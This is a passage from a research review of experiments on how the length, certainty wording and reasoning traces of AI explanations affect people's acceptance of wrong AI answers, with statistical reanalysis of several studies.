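The trivia questions are less reliable than the headlines. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment with Theta, links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 used them every time. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not account for all of this difference.

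The links Kim and colleagues provided were real and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support what they say. Several participants said they found an answer more credible just because it had sources, so bad sources could increase acceptance of wrong answers among the many people who never open them.

Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of providing sources. When Theta gave both, people accepted 77% of its wrong answers, close to the rate when it gave neither. They also clicked on sources slightly less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that people see less reason to check an answer when its explanation looks good.

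Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained a contradiction, including the one about Brazil's population. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. They accepted 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so acceptance was no higher with a contradictory explanation than with none.

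However, Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. They arose naturally in the explanations for three questions, and people might have doubted those answers anyway. But Si and colleagues also found that contradictions helped people reject wrong answers. Among people who had correctly rejected a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that its explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York cemetery.

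Contradictions are therefore an unreliable safeguard, because they depend on the model making a second mistake, and models that write more coherently will make fewer such mistakes. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects contradictions and highlights them for the user. That might help with long explanations, where the conflicting statements could be far apart, but not with an explanation that is consistent and wrong.

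In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty, and could open two short documents containing the evidence in the same window. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither.

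Explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, which was 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far higher rate than in the experiment with Theta. Participants who saw explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence.

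The result is good evidence that explanations don't always have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With about 70 people in each group, Warren and colleagues could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points, which is what Kim and colleagues observed when Theta gave no sources. The option to do more research also gave doubtful participants an easy way to avoid accepting a verdict.

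Si and colleagues had less success when they combined evidence with an explanation. People who saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the ten Wikipedia passages accepted 57% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 46% for people who saw only the passages. The amount of reading is one possible reason for the different results. The passages totaled nearly 1,900 words, and people with an explanation may have searched them mainly for signs that it was right.

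### When checking costs less than solving

People may have good reasons not to check an AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

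A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a correct answer is worth B to someone, the AI is right with probability q, and checking takes effort worth C and always leads to the correct answer. Accepting the answer unchecked is then worth qB on average, and checking it is worth B − C. Checking pays when

$$C < (1 - q)\,B$$

If a correct answer is worth a dollar and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 cents' worth of effort. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to two cents. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, and may accept almost all of its remaining mistakes. Each decision to skip checking can be sensible, even though the person would fail a test of spotting errors.

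Vasconcelos and colleagues think Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people little effort. To check a written argument for an LSAT answer, people have to read the question and think through the logic, which takes about as much effort as answering it themselves. So they either ignore the explanation or accept the AI's answer without checking it.

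Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with a task in which an explanation could save a lot of work. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path on the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in the small and medium mazes, but it made them do so less often in the largest, a 50 by 50 grid. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is easier than finding a way through a maze of that size.

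Four further experiments supported the account. The AI's path helped less when participants got it as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which are harder to check against the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also lowered overreliance. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to understand and when the mazes were harder.

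The second result matters for experiments in general because their participants usually earn little for being right. Someone choosing a medical treatment has far more at stake than someone deciding about a headline, and may check more carefully. But higher stakes help only if the person is able to check, and a patient may not know enough to test an explanation of a drug interaction.

Any wrong path through a maze has to cross a wall, which anyone can see without special knowledge. Most verbal explanations contain no such clear sign of error. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer if it is to help them make better decisions than they or the AI could alone, and that an accurate account of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. They concluded that explanations rarely let people verify answers,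 and that for many tasks no kind of explanation could.

The explanations from the other experiments show this difference. Readers could catch Theta's mistake about Brazil from the figures it gave. But when Si and colleagues had ChatGPT defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third in all-time wins. He ranks fifth, and a reader who does not know baseball could not tell from the sentence that it was wrong.

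Mathematics falls between the maze and the baseball claim. Some readers may be able to check that one line of algebra follows from the previous one even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A full derivation could make these readers less likely to accept a wrong answer, if they go through it and the error is in a step they understand.

### People who trust the AI too little

Greater acceptance is useful when people reject too many correct answers. Participants in the experiment with Theta rejected a third of its correct answers when they saw no explanation or sources. Theta was right half the time, so explanations raised participants' accuracy only slightly, from 45% to 48%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same change in acceptance would have raised their accuracy from 63% to 72%.

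Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason used this idea in *Adjust for Trust*. Their AI assistant showed an explanation supporting its advice when a user's trust was low, and one arguing against it when trust was high. In experiments on science questions and medical diagnoses, this reduced both unwarranted acceptance and unwarranted rejection of the advice, so an explanation can help sceptical users even if it would mislead trusting ones.

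The same explanation could therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, even if it affects people the same way in both. Researchers will tend to find a benefit if participants are sceptical and the AI is usually right, and harm if participants are trusting and the AI is often wrong.

### More than added length

Apart from the highlighted reviews and mazes, every explanation in these experiments added text to the bare answer. This doesn't show that longer text makes people accept wrong answers more often, because adding an explanation changes many things at once. In the case of Brazil, the explanation added several sentences, two population figures, a comparison and a confident tone to the word "yes". It also gave the impression that Theta had done some work. Any of these could have made people more likely to accept the answer.

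Even short explanations can persuade people. The arguments that misled people about LSAT questions were at most two sentences long, and Danry and colleagues got their effect with explanations of about the same length. This suggests that having a reason at all matters, but it does not show whether a longer one would have persuaded more people. Comparing short explanations in one experiment with long ones in another would reveal little, because the tasks, participants and AI systems differed so much.

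Marusich and colleagues compared explanations that differed in style but had similar average lengths, so a difference between their neutral and propagandistic explanations would be evidence about wording. Empty explanations, like those in the copying machine experiment, come closer to separating the effect of giving a reason from the effect of what it says, but they also add words.

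## Experiments that vary the length of the explanation

To test the effect of length alone, researchers have to give every participant an explanation and vary only how long it is. Few have done this. Depending on the experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, made no difference to how often they followed its advice, or helped them catch errors only up to a certain length. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different ranges of length and gave people different tasks.

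### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of LLM explanations and the certainty stated in them. The LLM explained its answer at length, briefly or not at all, and each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each of the 179 participants saw all nine combinations of length and certainty across 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two groups judged multiple-choice answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, on subjects such as high school physics, and a third group judged trivia answers by GPT-4o mini. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

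The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. Steyvers and colleagues report that the data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor for a difference between short explanations and none was over 100.

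Long explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. AUC, which measures this ability and is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. If confidence rose while this ability stayed the same, people must have become more confident in wrong answers as well as correct ones.

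Both AUC figures are probably low partly because the researchers assigned the statements of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right, which pushed people's confidence up and down at random. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, AUC was about 0.6. That is still poor compared with the models' own internal confidence, which separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

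In one of the physics questions, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. The short, confident explanation is a single sentence with the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. The long one uses the conservation of momentum, rules out two other options and repeats the answer. It has more words, more steps and better physics, and any of these could have raised confidence.

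The unsure versions differ even more. The short one ends by stating that a different option is correct, while the long one raises a doubt and then returns to the original answer. In cases like this, people may have trusted the longer text because it supported the answer and the shorter text did not.

Confidence also differs from acceptance. Someone whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60% to 70% would probably have accepted it anyway, while a rise from 45% to 55% could change their decision. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose their own answers, and they picked the AI's answer 82% of the time, but Steyvers and colleagues do not break this figure down by explanation length. The models tested are also old, and current models make fewer mistakes like the one about velocity, so their longer explanations may improve less on their short ones.

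### One reason or three

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) measured decisions instead of confidence. Its 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they studied ten past hiring decisions, chose whether to hire, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. Each correct choice earned 7.5 cents. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only the candidate's scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. This score carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct choice.

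A third of the participants saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another third saw one paragraph of reasoning (the brief version), and the rest saw that paragraph plus two more, each giving another reason for the same recommendation (the extensive version). In the example Chen and colleagues print, the brief version has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement when the AI had the same information | Agreement when the AI lacked the fit score | Gain in accuracy from the fit score |
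|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One reason | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When the AI lacked the fit score, a single reason raised agreement by four points. Two more reasons added only 0.4 points, well within chance. With about 250 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect if the two extra reasons had mattered as much as the first, but it could have missed an effect of a point or two. The gain in accuracy was also 1.2 points smaller with three reasons than with one. Chen and colleagues did not test this difference, because they compared each gain only with the gain for no reasoning, so the longer text may have done a little extra harm.

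They do not report how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, but their totals allow an estimate. Let R be the share of all decisions in which people followed a correct recommendation, and W the share in which they followed a wrong one. Hiring is a yes-or-no choice, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the correct choice. Showing reasoning therefore changes the two totals by

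$$\Delta\text{agreement} = \Delta R + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta\text{accuracy} = \Delta R - \Delta W$$

When the AI had the same information, showing three reasons instead of none raised agreement by 2.0 points. Accuracy therefore rose by at most 2.0 points, assuming that the reasoning did not make people reject more of the wrong recommendations. The fit score then improved accuracy by 3.2 points less for people who saw the reasoning, which left them at least 1.2 points less accurate than people who saw none. Their agreement was 4.4 points higher. Ignoring sampling error, these two differences imply that at least 2.8 of the 4.4 points came from following wrong recommendations. The same calculation for one reason gives at least 2.3 of 4.0 points.

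The printed example suggests why three reasons might have no more effect than one. The AI advises against a candidate because the company had once rejected someone with a better education and the same experience. That precedent is weak because the company had also hired someone with that better education and less experience. Only the extensive version mentions this hire, so it gave attentive readers a reason to doubt the advice along with two more reasons to follow it. The last paragraph of the extensive version mostly repeats that the candidate resembles people the company had turned down.

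The extensive version was also far shorter and tidier than the reasoning it came from. Chen and colleagues started with the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged it too long to show, and had an LLM condense it into three reasons that supported the decision. This removed the false starts and doubts in the original. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not choose until it finished. People who saw no reasoning waited about as long as those who saw one paragraph, while those who saw three paragraphs waited longest. The longer wait may have made the AI seem more thorough or made people impatient.

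### Fewer errors accepted at medium length

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that people would judge medium-length outputs most accurately. They showed 24 professionals 15 outputs by GPT-5, each about an item adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. One item was about whether a statement about free speech relies on a particular assumption about the history of democracy. Each output contained a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the output was correct. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had kept the analysis unchanged but put an error in the conclusion.

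The table gives acceptance rates as the researchers' statistical model estimated them, and the discrimination (d′) that follows from them.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 76% | 46% | 69% |
| 95% interval for wrong outputs accepted | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The evidence for this dip is weak. The seven wrong outputs were split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and one easily spotted error among the medium outputs could have produced most of the dip. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between short and medium outputs and 0.07 for that between medium and long ones. A real dip could occur if short outputs give people too little to check and people skim long ones.

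Friedman and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the outputs without setting their lengths in advance, then divided them into thirds by length. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. Each question had only one output, so an apparent effect of length could equally be due to differences between the questions. For example, GPT-5 may have written more about the harder ones. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty, but it can't separate their effect from the effect of length. It also didn't allow for differences between people, some of whom accept almost everything.

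The planted errors were also unusual. The analysis was sound, so it contradicted the wrong conclusion, and one participant noticed that "there is a switch at the end". In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory. So even if medium length helps, it may only help people notice contradictions, which many wrong explanations don't contain.

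### Other tests of length

Several other researchers have varied length in tasks where participants had no wrong AI answers to accept, so their results show only whether longer text persuades people.

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, had people choose a route, a matter of preference, with advice from an AI. The explanations were in Japanese. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of the AI's recommendation, but 300 characters raised it no more than 100 did. In a second experiment, acceptance was higher with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length had no effect on trust ratings.

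Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that extra text has no effect beyond about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. At that rate, the longest explanation would be about 500 words. But the effect could level off anywhere between 50 and 300 characters, because the significant differences they report are between explanations of 50 characters and those of 300 or more.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested even longer texts. GPT-4 tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. For some participants, the researchers told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, which cut its replies from 1,226 words to 588. The shorter replies reduced belief in the theory about as much as the full-length ones. In a second study, which used GPT-5.2, a single tailored message also worked about as well as a whole conversation. The AI became much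 less persuasive only when the researchers told it to use no facts or arguments.

The shorter replies may have worked because the model kept its best evidence and cut the rest. An LLM defending a wrong answer has less evidence worth keeping, so shortening its text might have a different effect. Costello and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a halving of the AI's effect, so they could have missed a smaller drop.

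*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 participants decided whether to accept proposed changes to a program. Participants agreed with the AI 67% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and 89% when they also saw its comments. Adding notes on specific lines of code lowered agreement to 77%, although participants rated their trust in the AI highest in this condition.

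Gao and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation prompts programmers to question the AI more. The AI's recommendations were always right, so the questioning led people to reject good advice. It might have helped if some recommendations had been wrong. The line-by-line notes changed where the explanation appeared as well as how much there was to read.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Lengths compared | What people did | Result | Main confound or limit |
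|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | About 9, 24–34 and 64–115 words | Estimated the chance that an answer was correct | Confidence rose with each increase, and discrimination did not improve | Longer text had more and sometimes better arguments |
| Chen and colleagues | None, about 60 and about 180 words | Chose, saw advice and chose again | Agreement rose with one reason but no further with three | Longer wait for the longest text, and no split by whether the AI was right |
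| Friedman and colleagues | 42–150 words, in three groups | Judged whether an output was correct | People accepted the fewest wrong outputs at medium length | Seven wrong outputs, and one length per question |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | None, and roughly 25–500 words | Accepted or rejected a route | Acceptance rose, then levelled off | No right answer |
| Costello and colleagues | 588 and 1,226 words | Rated belief in a conspiracy theory | No clear difference | Shorter replies may have kept the best facts |
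| Gao and colleagues | Recommendation alone, with comments, and with comments and notes | Accepted or rejected a code change | Agreement peaked with comments alone | AI always right, and a change of format |

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when we compare similar ranges of length. Steyvers and colleagues found that acceptance rose between explanations of about 30 words and about 100, and Maehigashi and Yamada found a rise between the equivalents of about 25 and 150 words. Chen and colleagues saw no clear rise from 60 words to 180, and Costello and colleagues saw none at much greater lengths. Acceptance may therefore rise until an explanation reaches 50 to 100 words and then stay roughly level. The results of Friedman and colleagues don't fit this pattern, but their study is the smallest and least controlled of the three direct tests.

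The results may have explanations other than a plateau. Probability estimates can show small changes that yes-or-no decisions do not show, so Steyvers and colleagues had a better chance of detecting a small effect of length. Participants in the hiring task also made a first choice before they saw any reasoning, and people tend to stick to their first choice. A longer explanation might have had more influence on someone who had not yet decided.

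Reading time could matter too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the kinds of explanation that took people longer to read also changed their minds more often. Longer explanations usually take more time to read, unless people skim them. If spending more time reading persuades people, acceptance could level off as explanations get longer simply because people stop reading.

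None of these researchers separated the number of steps from the number of words. In the hiring task, the words and the reasons tripled together and agreement barely changed, so neither is likely to have had a large effect over that range, unless one raised agreement while the other lowered it.

Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the content was the same. However, people can rate a review highly without accepting its verdict.

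In the experiments where answers could be right or wrong, all the explanations were under about 200 words. A reasoning model's full trace can be thousands of words long, so a plateau between 60 and 180 words is weak evidence about texts of that length.

### Stating how sure the model is

Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also responded strongly to the certainty expressed in the model's wording. They were least confident when the wording was "not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". The Bayes factor for each of these differences was over 100 for all three models. Such wording could help people reject wrong answers if it reflected how likely the model was to be right.

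LLMs have some of the necessary information, because they assign a probability to each possible answer. Ordinary explanations don't convey it well. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer, which tends to sound assured. They tested a simple rule that chooses the wording from the model's internal confidence, p:

$$
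\text{wording} =
\begin{cases}
\text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\
\text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\
\text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2
\end{cases}
$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.7 would come with the phrase "somewhat sure". The table compares people's judgements under this rule with their judgements of ordinary explanations.

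| Model | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording | AUC, model's own confidence | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that followed the rule by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so no participant used such a system. They also chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better. But when they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65. They found similar improvements in another experiment, with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more confident or less confident.

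Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to find a better one. This would matter less to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

Telling people in a few words that an AI is uncertain may do as much good as a paragraph explaining why. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with the same fact-checking design that Warren and colleagues used. People's confidence depended on whether the AI's certainty was high or low, and explaining why the AI was uncertain made no difference.

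The remedy depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested what happens when it is not. Seeing an LLM's answer widened the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and seeing the LLM's confidence as well widened it by 7.6 points. Even a well-calibrated model is sometimes sure of a wrong answer. Wording matched to its confidence would then present that answer with "I am sure", making people more likely to accept it.

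## Experiments that show users a full reasoning trace or a summary

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether seeing a reasoning model's full trace, or a summary of it, changes how people judge the answer. In one, people who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer. In the other, people who saw full traces got lower test scores, but they also used a different AI model. The researchers in that experiment did not report how often anyone adopted a wrong answer.

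### Traces for problems people could not solve

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions in an experiment with engineering exam problems. One group saw only DeepSeek R1's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers, and the discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from those rates.

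| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". Their table supports this only for the one-sided explanation. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged.

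People who saw the full trace judged the answers as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against (60.4% in both groups), and their d′ was slightly higher. People who saw a summary accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw nothing. These results conflict with the paper's claim that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

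People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the one-sided explanation, which the researchers limited to 250 words, and the fewest when they saw the arguments for and against, which could be twice as long. The full trace was the longest, so it should have had the largest effect if length alone made people accept wrong answers. If these differences are real, the arguments in the text matter more than its length.

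### How much could be chance

Each person judged four wrong answers, so each condition had about 100 such judgements. The reported percentages imply 96 in the answer-only and for-and-against groups and 100 in the others. The standard error of the difference between the full-trace group and the answer-only group is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.540 \times 0.460}{100} + \frac{0.542 \times 0.458}{96}} \approx 0.071$$

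The 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) on either side of the observed difference. The result is therefore consistent with the trace raising acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 68%, or lowering it to 40%. The same calculation gives wide intervals for the other conditions.

| Compared with the answer alone | Change in wrong answers accepted (95% interval) | Change in correct answers accepted (95% interval) |
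|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0 points (−14 to +14) | +15 points (+2 to +28) |
| Summary | −3 points (−17 to +11) | +6 points (−8 to +19) |
| One-sided explanation | +4 points (−10 to +18) | +14 points (+1 to +27) |
| Arguments for and against | −7 points (−21 to +7) | +7 points (−6 to +21) |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat one person's four judgements as independent. Some people accept almost everything, so their judgements resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the standard errors grow by a factor of

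$$\sqrt{1 + (4 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 1.26$$

The full trace's effect on correct answers would then no longer be statistically significant. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, because half of the judgements of wrong answers concern the same two problems. Everyone judged those two wrong answers, plus two that the researchers drew at random.

The results don't show that traces help people tell correct answers from wrong ones either. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points more than it raised acceptance of wrong ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in acceptance of wrong answers would need about 390 people per condition, even if each person's judgements were independent.

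### Why false trust can fall while people accept more errors

Palod and colleagues focus on false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If H is the acceptance rate for correct answers, F the rate for wrong answers and q the share of the AI's answers that are correct, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-q)F}{qH + (1-q)F}$$

False trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, although people who saw that explanation accepted more wrong answers. They also accepted many more correct answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted. The full trace lowered false trust to 41.9% because people accepted more correct answers, while the number of wrong answers they accepted barely changed.

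The paper's introduction nevertheless reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But according to a footnote, the answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust, possibly because its members knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

False trust is useful for estimating how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong, but it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If 90% of the answers had been correct and people had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would have been about 9% without an explanation and 7% with the full trace, even though both groups would still have accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

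### Traces that people found helpful

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 59% with the full trace and 57% with a summary. False trust in these cases was lowest with the full trace, at 44%. These groups are even smaller than the conditions they come from, but the results show no sign that traces mislead the people least able to check them.

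After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes for 57% of the full traces and 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written those without access to R1's reasoning.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how acceptance differed between traces that people found helpful and those they did not.

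| Full trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not found helpful | 53% | 22% |

People may accept almost any answer once they feel they have followed the reasoning. If so, the average could have stayed at 54% because clear traces raised acceptance while confusing ones lowered it. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had already decided an answer was wrong might have been less willing to call its trace helpful.

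### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues compare the arguments for and against an answer to a peer review that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The model wrote these arguments without information about whether the answer was correct, and it had to give reasons against every answer, including correct ones.

For the integral that R1 solved correctly, the case against R1's answer listed ways such a calculation could go wrong, such as forgetting to halve the result, but did not show that R1 had made any of these mistakes. Objections this general apply to almost any solution, so they may make people more sceptical without helping them find errors.

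Adding counterarguments to the one-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of correct answers by 6 points, but either drop could be due to chance. This comparison is the best test of the counterarguments because both conditions made a case for the answer.

If both effects are real, the remedy's value depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right half the time, people would avoid nearly two wrong answers for every correct one they rejected. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 11 correct answers for every wrong one they avoided. The remedy could still be worthwhile where a single error does serious harm. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant reduced the problem of rejected correct answers by giving arguments against its own advice only when a user's trust was high.

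### Test scores with and without traces

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style reasoning problems with help from a chatbot. Participants had to send it at least one message about each problem and could ask follow-up questions. They saw either the answer alone, a summary of the chatbot's reasoning with the answer, or a full reasoning trace before the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that each of the two models they used answered five of the ten correctly.

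| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw full traces scored significantly lower than those who saw a summary or only the answer, although they thought they had done about as well. Trust was significantly higher with a full trace or a summary than with the answer alone.

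Besides seeing the trace, the full-trace group used a different model, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, because only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning are available. Two models with the same score may still write in different styles. The models also generated their responses during the experiment, so their answers may sometimes have differed from those they gave when the researchers selected the problems.

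People in this group also had to click a button to see the model's answer, and could respond without clicking it. Fernandes and colleagues expected the button to encourage people to think for themselves, which would make the lower scores more surprising. But it could have lowered scores if some people tried to work out the answer from a long trace and got it wrong.

A lower score does not establish overreliance, because people also score lower when they reject more of the AI's correct answers. Suppose an AI answers five of ten problems correctly, and people who see only its answers adopt 4.5 of the correct ones on average and solve 1.7 of the other five problems themselves, for a total of 6.2. Their score would fall to 5.5 if they copied more of the AI's errors and solved only 1.0 of those five, or if they still solved 1.7 but adopted only 3.8 of the correct answers.

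In their comments, about 35% of the full-trace group described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. If these participants copied every answer, they would have scored about five, and the others would have averaged 5.7 with the full trace and 6.5 with the summary. The extra copying would then explain only about 0.1 of the 0.65-point gap between the groups. The rest could come from the different model, the button or confusion caused by the trace itself.

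Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids these problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to click for its answer. The summary changed the average score by −0.07 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.4 to +0.2. People shown the summary may still have accepted more of the AI's answers, because accepting more correct ones would raise the score, accepting more wrong ones would lower it, and the two effects could nearly cancel out.

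Neither kind of reasoning helped people recognise their own mistakes. The AUC for their confidence in their answers was between 0.56 and 0.59 in all three groups, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Participants had little financial reason to check the AI, because the researchers offered a bonus for estimating their score accurately rather than for solving the problems.

### Whether people read the trace

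A trace can help people find an error only if they read it, and people seem to skim long ones. Palod and colleagues expected their study to take about 20 minutes, which allows two and a half minutes for each of the eight problems and its rating questions. Few participants could have checked several hundred words of calculus in that time.

In the LSAT experiment, people rated the workload about the same whether they saw a full trace, a summary or neither. The full-trace group took 51 minutes on average, and the summary group took 59. The full-trace group may have skimmed, although the models may also have differed in speed. About one in ten described the trace as a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to summarise it.

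In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people who saw DeepSeek R1's traces reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than people who saw summaries or post-hoc explanations. The LSAT experiment did not find a difference in effort.

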